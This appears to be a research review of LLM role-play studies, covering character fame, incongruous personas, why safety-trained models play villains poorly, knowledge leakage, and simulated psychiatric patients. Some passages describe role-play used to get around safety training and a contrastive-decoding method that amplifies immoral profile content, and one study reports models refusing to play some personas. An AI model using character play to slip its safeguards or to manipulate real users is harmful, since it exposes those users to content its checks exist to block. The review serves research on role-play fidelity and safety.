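Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to favor what it already knows about a character over what the prompt says. The scores are compatible with that, but reasoning usually helped with invented characters too, though by less. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score in English rose from 16.78 to 32.79 on established characters and from 12.42 to 21.07 on invented ones. The smallest Qwen model was an exception, as its score on invented characters in English fell from 13.42 to 10.52.

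I would be cautious about the size of these gaps.

Each comparison is between five characters and five others, so one unusually easy or difficult character could shift the result noticeably. The scores are also relative to the baseline model, GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 happens to be good at following an invented profile, every other model will look worse at invented characters, even if it plays them as well as it plays famous ones.

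Reasoning helps role-play on some tests but not others. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) evaluated 24 models on six benchmarks. Telling a model to think step by step was more likely to lower its score on four of them, but it raised scores on the other two, RoleBench and InCharacter. Models trained specifically to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, generally did poorly.

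Feng and colleagues then read cases in which reasoning had made one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, worse at role-playing. They concluded that the model was dividing its attention between solving a problem and playing a part, and that the orderly, formal style of its reasoning carried over into the character's speech.

DeepSeek-R1 was among the best models in FURINA, which seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' results. Different scoring methods may explain the conflict. Four of Feng and colleagues' benchmarks compare the output with a fixed answer, while FURINA's judge picks the better of two replies. An elaborate, inventive reply could easily win that comparison and still share few words with a fixed answer. Feng and colleagues also did not separate famous characters from obscure ones, so their results don't directly test Wu and colleagues' explanation.

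### Common traits in rare combinations

A role can also be uncommon because its traits rarely occur together. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people. Its example is a political liberal who supports more military spending.

Each persona combined a demographic label with an opinion from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. Seven models wrote statements in each persona's voice, and GPT-4 decided which of two opposing opinions each statement supported. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

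| Topic | Opinion with no demographic label | Opinion with a group likelier to hold it | Opinion with a group less likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas, with the largest gap in politics. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the demographic label. The column without a label supports this explanation, because the models could generate good arguments for the same opinions when the prompt didn't attach an unexpected group to them. The problem was therefore not missing information about the opinions. The label made the stereotypical view likely enough to override an explicit instruction.

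In Pew's data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. People with this mix of views are rarer in the models' output than in life.

Preference training helped with steerability but made the portrayals narrower. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model and showed almost no gap on race and gender, though its political score still fell from 100.0 to 83.5. It also wrote the least varied statements, with a semantic diversity of 0.186, compared with 0.535 for a 70-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. (Semantic diversity here is the average distance in meaning between pairs of statements written for the same persona.)

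Sometimes a model will not play such a person at all. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes this as a failure of both imagination and safety training. It reports that one model declined to introduce itself as someone with an intellectual disability, and that some refusals involved personas the model treated as contradictory.

A demographic label alone can produce stereotypes too. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were less varied than most, while those by male personas were among the most varied. Models answered in a language other than English for up to 10.5% of Hispanic personas, but for at most 0.8% of personas from other racial groups. However, the simulated opinions were closest to real survey answers for Black personas and furthest for White ones. The groups that models describe with little variety are therefore not always the ones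 whose opinions they get most wrong, and the amount of text about a group predicts neither well.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that uses real survey respondents instead of two-part personas. The researchers gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the respondents' backgrounds and asked for the respondents' answers on seven topics. With a prompt alone, the models averaged 27% to 29% accuracy. On politics all three scored exactly 13.8%, as one would expect if each gave the same default answers for every respondent. A trained method that also used several rounds of dialogue raised the averages to between 38% and 41%. These averages combine expected and unexpected answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the unexpected ones.

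### Known and unknown characters with equally full profiles

None of these comparisons varied only the characters' fame while keeping their descriptions equally detailed. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote 211 profiles with the same 28 fields, covering personal details, personality, relationships, motives and abilities. The 109 known characters came from fan encyclopedias about 34 films, dramas and animations.

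Each of the 102 unknown characters began as a combination of random demographic details, a personality trait and a genre. A language model discarded combinations that did not make sense, another wrote stories based on the remaining combinations, and the profiles summarised those stories. Profiles of known characters averaged 622 words, and those of unknown characters averaged 551.

Jun and colleagues also varied the format of the profiles and the morality of the characters. They rewrote each structured profile as continuous prose, and they had GPT-4o classify the characters, 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. Three people labelled a sample of 40 characters, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's for 90% of them.

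Five open models then played the characters in PersonaGym's interviews and CoSER's acted scenes. GPT-4o judged both, scoring the interviews from 1 to 5. Each scene had three characters and 18 turns, and counted as immoral if at least two of the characters were immoral.

| Model | PersonaGym: unknown minus known | PersonaGym: immoral minus moral | CoSER: unknown minus known | CoSER: immoral minus moral |
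|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.07 | −0.35 | +2.77 | −6.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.04 | −0.33 | +1.70 | −8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.05 | −0.32 | +2.00 | −5.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | −0.20 | +2.01 | −6.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.01 | −0.29 | +4.53 | −9.22 |

A character's fame made almost no difference in the interviews. In the acted scenes, unknown characters scored higher with every model, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. Prose and structured profiles did about equally well, with small differences in both directions. Morality had a much larger effect, which was significant for every model on both tests. Human ratings showed the same pattern, with known and unknown characters differing by at most 0.11 on a five-point scale and moral characters scoring 0.13 to 0.50 higher than immoral ones.

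Jun and colleagues call the effect of fame negligible, which is fair for PersonaGym. On CoSER, however, DeepSeek's fame gap is 4.53 points, about half the size of its moral gap.

The researchers think models play unknown characters better in long scenes because stored knowledge about a famous character competes with the profile. As scenes grew from 6 to 24 turns, scores for known characters fell, while scores for unknown characters often rose. Qwen3-8B also paid 11% to 15% more attention to its own earlier output, relative to that output's share of the text, when it played known characters.

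The attention measurements are weaker evidence. Known profiles were about 13% longer, and adding text elsewhere in the prompt raises this measure even if attention stays the same. Attention to recent output also doesn't show whether the model is using stored knowledge.

### Changing one part of a profile

To check that the differences came from the profiles' content, Jun and colleagues paired each known character with the most similar unknown one, swapped only their personal details, and had two of the models play the edited characters. Scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18 on PersonaGym and changed by about one point or less on CoSER. The rest of a famous character's profile may still have made the character recognisable, so the swap probably removed only some of the advantage of fame.

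Changing a character's morals had a far larger effect. When Jun and colleagues rewrote moral characters as immoral, CoSER scores fell by 22.17 points for Qwen3-235B and 19.89 for DeepSeek. Rewriting immoral characters as moral raised scores by only 3.47 and 1.79 points. Changing only the motives of moral characters still lowered scores by 12.17 and 15.53 points.

These drops are much larger than the original gaps of 8.40 and 9.22 between moral and immoral characters, so the rewriting must have changed more than the characters' morals. It may have produced incongruous characters, such as a kind and generous doctor whose goal is now to ruin her patients. This can't fully explain the drops, because giving an immoral character good motives creates a similar mismatch, and those scores rose.

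Jun and colleagues helped identify a cause by testing OLMo 3.1 32B just before and just after DPO, a form of preference training. On CoSER's measure of character fidelity, scores for moral characters rose from 15.88 to 16.67, while scores for immoral ones fell from 13.44 to 7.01. A later version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, still scored only 7.58 for immoral characters.

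This is what we would expect from suppression, since the profiles supplied the same information each time and only the training differed. But the moral characters already led by 4.53 points in the average CoSER score before preference training with DPO, which widened the lead to 7.63. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may simply be harder to act.

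Fidelity scores dropped most when a character's goals and moral outlook were immoral, and stayed fairly steady when the immoral content was in the personality traits. Immoral characters scored higher when a decoding method amplified the immoral parts of their profiles. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the drop, that the judge simply gives immoral content lower scores.

### Thin prompts, rich prompts

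These studies conflict less than they seem to. Sadeq and colleagues asked about facts from stories, and many of the answers were not in the profile. Jun and colleagues supplied around 150 facts about each character and asked the model to behave accordingly. Obscurity hurts performance when the model isn't given the facts it needs, but has little effect when it is, as one would expect if a good prompt can replace stored knowledge. Peng and Chen's anonymisation study fits this explanation, since most scores barely changed when the characters' names were removed but their profiles were kept.

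FURINA fits less well, because its invented characters had profiles too. Its small number of characters and its relative scoring may explain some of the gap, and reasoning may explain more of it if reasoning does draw a model away from the prompt. A direct test would be to give famous and obscure characters profiles of several lengths, run the same models with and without reasoning, and see whether the gap closes as the profiles get longer.

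Jun and colleagues say that their null result applies to rich, matched profiles, and that familiarity may still matter when profiles are sparse or poor. A more important limit for the 2023 conjecture is how the unknown characters were made. They are new individuals, but language models assembled them from ordinary ages, jobs and temperaments, and a language model discarded combinations that seemed incoherent. That filter may have removed exactly the kind of people that Liu and colleagues found difficult for models to play.

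An unknown accountant in a new story is a much easier role than a people-smuggler, or someone whose job did not exist when the model was trained. The model can combine the accountant's profile with plenty of general knowledge. For a truly unfamiliar occupation, it may lack the background needed to understand the profile, and 600 words about one person may not supply it. The study doesn't test unfamiliar occupations of this kind.

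The test also measures faithfulness only against the profile, so a model could get everything the profile leaves out wrong and still score well. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the 2023 conjecture, that models are worse at rare roles when they have to supply the missing details themselves, and when the role contradicts a stereotype.

### Characters who know too much

A character's fame can also make a model's portrayal worse, because the model was trained on the whole story, including parts the character doesn't know. *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Inspector Lestrade confirming a correct deduction that Holmes made at Baker Street, even though Lestrade wasn't in the room at the time.

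Their remedy, ReverieMem, builds a separate memory for each character from the novel. One layer holds first-person summaries of the scenes the character took part in. Another holds facts, each with a list of the characters who could know it through taking part, watching, belonging to an organisation, or common knowledge. A third holds examples of how the character speaks and behaves in different situations. To answer a question, the system first recalls relevant scenes, then searches only the facts available to that character. If it finds no support for an answer, it prompts the model to say so in the character's voice.

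Tang and colleagues tested it with 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer, and in the other 1,944 the right choice was to decline. They combine the two accuracies, a for recall and r for refusal, in a weighted harmonic mean:

K = 4386 / (2442/a + 1944/r)

The combined score is low for a system that does well on only one kind of question. Ordinary retrieval from the whole book got 63.8% of the recall questions right but only 10.0% of the refusal questions, for a combined score of 18.9. ReverieMem got 68.1% and 81.2% right, for a combined score of 73.3. The next-best system, BookWorld, scored 38.7.

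Much of this came from the lists of who could know what. Without that restriction, the score fell to 52.6 even though the facts were the same, and with the lists scrambled it fell to 41.6. But the same kind of list also determined which questions a character should decline, so ReverieMem had something close to the answer key for refusals, which the other systems lacked. The result shows that accurate lists are useful, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system would do with lists from someone else.

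Better boundaries also did not always improve the stories. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote open-ended scenes, a judge preferred ReverieMem's character fidelity to that of a plain profile prompt in only 30.4% of comparisons.

The prompt can also give a model information that its character shouldn't know. Games and simulations often give the model a full description of the scene, with notes on who can hear or see what. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models follow those notes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who speaks no Spanish what the mechanics said.

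Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. Zhang measures the leak as the share of replies that name the fact from their own scene minus the share that name the twin's, which cancels out lucky guesses. If 70% of replies named the right object or place and 3% named the twin's, the leak would be 67 percentage points.

Across 11 open-weight models, the leak averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points for speech out of earshot. Most of these models answered correctly when asked, out of character, whether the character could hear or understand the speech, but they failed to apply this when speaking as the character.

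The strongest current models do much better. GPT-6 Sol leaked less than one point in every core condition, and Claude Opus 5.5 leaked at most 5.4. In at least 99% of replies, both models used information the character was allowed to have. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26.0 points when the scene only listed the character's languages, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked 71.2.

More reasoning helped some models a great deal. Sonnet's leak fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points at high effort, but most of the open models that Zhang tested changed little, and one got worse. Leaks also depended on the prompt's layout. Gemma-4-31B went from no leak to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the scene data were arranged.

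The reliable fix was to keep the secret out of the prompt. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The average leak across four kinds of hidden event fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters used permitted information as before.

A model can still reveal facts it learned in training after they are filtered out of the prompt. For example, a model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school may mention a spell he learns later. RoleFact reduced such errors with GPT-3.5 from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 answers about particular scenes. These errors are easier to prevent with an invented character like Edda Marsh, because the training text contains nothing about her later life.

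## Why do models play selfish and villainous characters poorly?

A detailed profile can make up for a character's obscurity, but models still play immoral characters worse than moral ones. In the study by Jun and colleagues, every model scored lower on immoral characters, even though their profiles were about as detailed as those of moral characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured the gap with more characters and a finer moral scale, and attributed it to safety training.

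### Eight hundred characters on a moral scale

Yi and colleagues took characters from the novels in the CoSER collection and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them into four levels:

- Paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- Flawed but good characters mean well but have failings or use questionable methods.
- Egoists put their own interests first, though they don't necessarily wish anyone harm.
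- Villains set out to hurt others or cause chaos, like the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon in George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels.

Yi and colleagues' benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 200 characters at each level. In every prompt, they told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's name, profile and scene. They chose the acting frame to distinguish weak portrayals from refusals. An LLM judge deducted points for lapses.

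The study ranked 18 model versions from 2025 or earlier, including GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and several DeepSeek models. It also compared third-person prompts ("You are playing the role of") with first-person ones ("You are the character of"), and tested seven models with and without reasoning.

| Test | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
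| Third-person prompt | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| First-person prompt | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Reasoning off | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Reasoning on | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Almost three quarters of the total drop in scores comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. That drop ranged from 0.24 points for DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Scores fall only another 0.09 points between the egoists and the villains, so the models already have trouble with characters who are merely selfish.

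The wording of the prompt made little difference. Reasoning also made little difference on average, but with it DeepSeek V3.1's villain score rose from 2.71 to 2.82, while GLM-4.5's fell from 2.69 to 2.55.

### How scheming turns into shouting

Yi and colleagues labelled each character with several traits and calculated the average deduction for each trait. Deductions averaged 3.41 points for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the negative traits with the largest deductions were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Cruelty had a smaller deduction of 3.33.

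One example is a scene between Maeve and Erawan, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel. In the book, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan to get into his tower, and he turns her down. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary conversation in which each probes the other for weaknesses, and the judge deducted 8 points. In the version by Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning, Maeve insults Erawan and gives away the location of a key, which she should have used to bargain. Erawan shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces. The judge deducted 16 points.

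Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than aggression, so a model that has to write a schemer falls back on anger. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) offers some support. The study amplified patterns of internal activity associated with antisocial personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The model became more callous and took more pleasure in cruelty, but deception seemed to resist the change, and the paper suggests that safety training may have made deception specifically harder to amplify. However, the study tested only one model and had no version from before safety training for comparison, so the cause remains a guess.

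Loyalty doesn't fit this account. Of the ten most common traits, it had the highest deduction at every moral level, from 3.43 among paragons to 3.74 among villains, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress it. Loyalty may be hard to portray because it depends on a character's history with particular people, which a profile can easily leave out. The trait averages also don't separate the effects of traits that occur together, since a character who is both loyal and cruel counts towards both averages.

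### Good chatbots and good villains

Yi and colleagues compared models' scores for playing villains with their scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but ranked fourteenth at playing villains. Across all 18 entries, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.02, which indicates almost no relationship.

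Arena rank may also fail to predict how well models play heroes, in which case the result is about role-play in general rather than villains. All the models tested were also strong chatbots, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range of ability.

Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety training have the most trouble playing villains, citing the low villain rankings of the Claude models. But a low ranking could mean that a model plays all characters poorly, so the drop in score from paragons to villains is a better test. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest drop of the seven models (0.75), but Grok 4 Fast was close behind (0.72) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was average (0.64). With reasoning on, Sonnet had the largest drop (0.81). These results show a slight pattern at best, and the study didn't measure how much safety training each model received.

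### The safety-training explanation, step by step

The explanation depends on four claims:

1. Safety training makes a model less likely to lie, manipulate or act selfishly.
2. This effect carries over into fiction, where the model is speaking as someone else.
3. A faithful portrayal of a selfish or villainous character needs that conduct.
4. The resulting loss is large enough to account for the gap in scores.

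Few people would dispute the effect on lying and manipulation, because developers intend it. It is harder to establish whether the effect carries over to assigned roles. The best evidence comes from Jun and colleagues, who compared the same model before and after preference training. Its fidelity fell by almost half for immoral characters but rose slightly for moral ones.

Ordinary roles also provide evidence. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 23,871 dilemmas for 7,957 invented people, most of them defined by a job or a hobby. Each dilemma sets the role's interests against an ethical norm, and the model has to choose between them and explain its choice. In one, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem when doing so could delay an urgent shipment.

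Twelve of the 17 models chose the role's interests in fewer than half of the dilemmas. Some newer models did this far less often than their predecessors. The share fell from 59% with GPT-4.1 to 25% with GPT-5.1, and from 51% with DeepSeek V3 to 23% with V3.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share, 13%.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean a bad portrayal, because plenty of real compliance officers would report the problem. GPT-4o wrote the values that counted as the role's own, following instructions to make them oppose the ethical ones. The study shows that a job description alone rarely overrides a model's usual morals, but it doesn't establish how often it should.

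Profile edits by Jun and colleagues support the claim that portrayals need bad conduct. Giving a moral character only an immoral goal, or only immoral principles, lowered scores in acted scenes almost as much as making all its motives immoral. The drop seems to come mainly from what the character wants, although mismatched profiles may explain some of it.

Safety training probably accounts for only part of the gap. In the before-and-after comparison, about 40% of the final gap in overall score and about three quarters of the gap in character fidelity appeared during preference training. Before this stage, the model had already learned from example answers by an assistant, which may also have made it worse at playing selfish and villainous characters. Testing the base model would help show how much of the remaining gap is unrelated to assistant training.

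### Other explanations for the gap

A scarcity of villains in the fiction models have read may contribute to the last 0.09-point drop in scores, from egoists to villains, but it can't explain the earlier drops. Villains make up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals from which Yi and colleagues drew their test set, and fiction in general may have a similar mix. However, egoists make up 27.5%, more than the paragons' 23.6%, and the largest drop comes at the egoists. If scarcity were the main cause, scores would also fall steeply from egoists to villains, where they barely change.

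Biased judges are harder to rule out. Yi and colleagues used an LLM judge and reported no human ratings. In the study by Jun and colleagues, human raters agreed with the LLM judge about immoral characters, although only one person rated each portrayal. Scores also rose when Jun and colleagues amplified immoral content, which rules out a judge that gives more weight to niceness than to the profile. A milder bias remains possible, since a judge might score a more faithful villain higher but still score every villain slightly below an equally well-played hero.

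Villains may also be harder to play, because a schemer has to hide his goal while pursuing it, whereas a good character can usually say what he means. This would explain why immoral characters scored lower even before preference training. It doesn't explain why fidelity to immoral profiles then fell, since the characters were no harder than before. Reasoning didn't help in the tests by Yi and colleagues, though it might be expected to if the difficulty lies in the scheming. Reasoning can also make a character's speech stiff and formal, which could cancel out any benefit.

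The length bonus in the scoring formula is another possible cause. If paragons spoke about four more turns per scene than villains, without making more mistakes, the bonus alone would produce the whole 0.59-point gap. Yi and colleagues don't report the number of turns for each moral level. Monsieur Bamatabois, a very minor figure in *Les Misérables*, had the smallest deduction of any villain (0.28), so the size of a part affects the raw deductions.

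Suppression by training is the best supported of these explanations, because only the comparison of models before and after training holds the characters, profiles and judge constant. However, that comparison covers only one family of models. The difficulty of the roles probably explains some of the poor performance that suppression doesn't.

### Amplifying the suppressed parts of a profile

If suppression is the cause, some of the lost fidelity should be recoverable without retraining. Jun and colleagues tried to recover it with field-aware contrastive decoding, which runs the model with two versions of a character's profile and exaggerates the difference between the results.

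One version is the full profile. For the other, the system deletes every field that a classifier called MoralBERT labels immoral, except personal details such as name and age. For Professor Moriarty, it deletes the goal of building a criminal empire but keeps the description of his emotional self-control. If fewer than six fields remain besides the personal details, the system adds some that cause models little trouble, such as how extraverted the character is.

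At each step, the model scores every possible next word or word fragment twice, once with each profile. The system then combines the scores:

z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

Here z_full is the score with the full profile, z_clean is the score with the cleaned profile, and α sets the strength. Jun and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose a model playing Moriarty is choosing between "help" and "ruin" to say what he will do to a rival. With the full profile, "help" scores 2.0 and "ruin" 1.5, so the model favours "help". With the cleaned profile, the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. The combined score for "help" is 2.0 + (2.0 − 3.0) = 1.0, and for "ruin" it is 1.5 + (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.5. The full profile had already moved the model towards "ruin" compared with the cleaned one, and doubling that shift makes "ruin" score higher than "help".

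Jun and colleagues tested the method on acted scenes with two models.

| Model and measure | Moral, ordinary | Moral, contrastive | Immoral, ordinary | Immoral, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, character fidelity | 11.39 | 13.91 | 6.39 | 14.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, overall | 24.88 | 27.07 | 18.88 | 22.57 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, character fidelity | 27.12 | 26.22 | 15.78 | 24.38 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, overall | 35.04 | 34.31 | 29.15 | 32.09 |

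Fidelity to immoral characters more than doubled with Qwen and rose by about half with Mistral, while fidelity to moral characters fell little or not at all. The overall gap shrank from 6.00 to 4.50 points with Qwen and from 5.89 to 2.22 with Mistral. Human ratings of Qwen's immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25 out of 5, but ratings of Mistral's rose only from 3.39 to 3.47.

Telling Qwen to stay in character was much less effective. It raised the overall score for immoral characters only from 18.88 to 19.70 and lowered the score for moral ones.

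Some of the benefit may have little to do with morality. When Jun and colleagues deleted all the value-related fields, both moral and immoral, from the second profile, Qwen's score for immoral characters still rose to 21.11, a gain of more than half the full improvement. Qwen also played moral characters more faithfully under the standard method. It may underuse the values in any profile, especially immoral ones.

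The method runs the model twice for every word and needs access to the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full. It also seems to make harmful output slightly more common. The share of immoral characters' lines that a safety classifier flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.69% with Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% with Mistral. These rates are low, but the conversations were between models, with no user trying to extract anything dangerous. The classifier also judged one line at a time, so it would miss manipulation that builds up over a long conversation.

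### Whether developers should close the gap

Fiction has the most obvious need for better villains, since a story in which every schemer loses his temper is a poor one. Training exercises need them too, because practising against a bully who gives in after two polite sentences will prepare a negotiator badly for a real bully.

In social simulations, playing selfish characters poorly can produce wrong results that look right. For example, a simulated market with no cheats will make any safeguard against cheating look unnecessary. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested agents on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Agents with greedy beliefs nearly always picked greedy strategies, but the outcomes still fell short of what the researchers expected of greedy players.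 The paper suggests that training in cooperation is responsible, but this can't fully explain the result, because selfless agents also fell short of what was expected of them.

The problem also affects simulated members of the public. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found this bias when it had models rate motives and character traits as survey respondents would. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, tested in October 2026, so the evidence no longer comes only from 2025 models.

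Choosing a different model may help. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) put more than 200 agents in a simulated city where they could move house to benefit either themselves or the whole population. Some models behaved as egoists who adapted to circumstances, and others behaved as altruists. Li and colleagues suggest using the egoistic models to simulate complex human societies.

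One reason to leave the gap alone is that people use role-play to get around safety training. A model that ignores this training whenever someone asks for a villain will ignore it for anyone who learns to ask that way. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, trained Llama 3 8B on role-play data in which villains supplied between 0% and 50% of the dialogue. As the share rose, the model got better at role-play but worse on tests about offensive and biased language. Those tests were multiple-choice, so they measured whether the model recognised such language, not whether it produced any.

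Some harmful content adds nothing to a portrayal. Tang and colleagues give the example of the Joker, who can either explain how to build a bomb or talk about why he loves chaos. The second answer is safer and portrays him better. Their method trains a model to set target scores for safety and role-play before each reply, and to favour safety when a user's question closely matches the villain's dangerous interests. It improved safety scores and left role-play scores about the same.

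Bomb instructions can be left out without hurting a scene, but manipulation is harder to remove because a manipulative character has to be convincing. The manipulation is fairly harmless when its target is another character and the user is reading along, but when the target is the user, as in a companion app, the flattery and guilt work on a real person however the character is labeled.

Operators can therefore allow more in a story between characters than in a private conversation with a user, and they can give users a way out, such as a safeword. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a test role with one, a lich-king called Lord Malachar who has to stay menacing and reject every offer of friendship. If the user says "lantern", he should calm the scene down or pause it. A safeword works well against an openly frightening villain, but it protects less against a skilled manipulator, whose target may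 not realise they need it.

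## Why do simulated psychiatric patients resemble one another?

Single transcripts of simulated patients with depression are often plausible, but when researchers compare many of these patients, they find nearly the same symptoms and nearly the same speed of improvement. The explanations for why models play minor characters and villains poorly would predict a fairly good portrayal here, because models are trained on a great deal of text about depression and playing a patient takes no lying or cruelty.

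Psychiatric patients are also the best-studied example of the "psychology characters" that the 2023 survey of agents suspected models of playing badly.

### Why trainees need patients who differ

Student therapists often practise on each other. For *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve mental health experts and trainees, and every expert said that training had not prepared them for the unpredictability of real patients. They also called role-play with fellow students unrealistic.

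Wang and colleagues built a simulator for trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats unhelpful thoughts and beliefs as a main cause of continuing distress. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 "cognitive models", each linking an invented patient's history and core beliefs to a situation, the thoughts it triggers, and the resulting emotions and behaviour. GPT-4 played the patient in one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, rambling or eager to please. The trainee talked to the patient, tried to reconstruct the cognitive model, and compared the attempt with the original.

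Twenty practitioners judged these patients closer to real ones than a GPT-4 patient given only a general description of depression or anxiety. Thirteen social work students thought the practice improved their skills. Both findings are impressions, but *The Average Patient* (2026) cites a later randomised study of more than ninety novice counsellors in which practice with simulated clients improved measured skill. If simulated patients can teach good habits, they can presumably also teach bad ones, such as not asking about sleep because every depressed patient in training slept badly.

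Developers also use simulated patients to test AI therapists and systems that assess symptoms. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PATIENTACT* that clients who confide at once and accept every suggestion inflate a therapist's score. An AI therapist could pass such a test without facing a client who resists.

### The same total, different symptoms

Clinicians often measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of being better off dead. The patient rates how often each was a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the maximum total is 27.

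Two people can reach the same total with different answers. Suppose one patient gives a 3 to sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration, and another gives a 3 to low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness and restlessness, and each gives a 0 to everything else. Both score 12, but their answers differ by 3 points on each of eight items, or 24 points altogether. Two simulated patients might each give a 2 to three symptoms and a 1 to the other six. They also score 12, but if only one of their 2s is on a different symptom, their answers differ by 2 points altogether.

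*The Average Patient* applies this measure to 17 models and eight questionnaires, which cover depression, anxiety, general distress, bodily symptoms, obsessions and compulsions, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. The persona was a single line, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression". The researchers compared each completed form only with forms from real people who had the same total score, or nearly the same on the longest scales. For the PHQ-9, the real answers came from 41,714 adults in an American health survey.

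Wherever there was enough data to compare, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients. The gap was smallest on a short post-traumatic stress questionnaire and largest for GPT-5.2 on the PHQ-9. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, the average difference was about 7 points between two real people and 0.8 to 2.4 points between two forms from the same model.

The simulated patients reported too many symptoms, each at a middling level. When total scores were in the same range, simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms on at least 99% of forms, compared with 47% to 60% for real people. Simulated patients answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of items, compared with 10% to 15% for real people.

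The result was the same in a clinical sample, which may be a better standard for psychiatric patients than a survey of the general public. Among 2,359 older adults in rural China entering a depression trial, answers varied 3.2 to 8.2 times as much as the models' did. These patients were also less likely than survey respondents with the same total scores to report all nine symptoms (2.5% against 5.0%).

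The study didn't test any of the strongest models of late 2026. Its newest models included GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.5. More capable models may not do much better, though. In the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model produced the most varied patients and the largest produced the least varied, while in the GPT-4o family the larger model's patients were somewhat more varied. With reasoning, some models matched the severity they were told to portray much more often (GPT-5-mini went from 52% to 98% of forms), but their patients still had nearly every symptom.

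### How people fake an injury

Clinical psychologists study faked illness by asking healthy people to feign a disorder and comparing their answers with those of patients. *The Average Patient* uses data from one such study, in which university students completed a 20-item questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. Sixty-nine students had suffered a physical or psychological injury. Of the uninjured students, 46 answered honestly and 39 imagined claiming a tuition discount meant for injured students. These 39 were told that nobody would find out.

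The fakers said "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a ratio not clearly different from 1. For honest uninjured students, the ratio was 0.99. When models played an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37, and for most models it was below 0.2.

A person with no clinical training can therefore leave some symptoms out when faking a disorder, which 17 language models could not do. This may be because a faker imagines a particular injury and its consequences, while a model draws on descriptions of the disorder in general.

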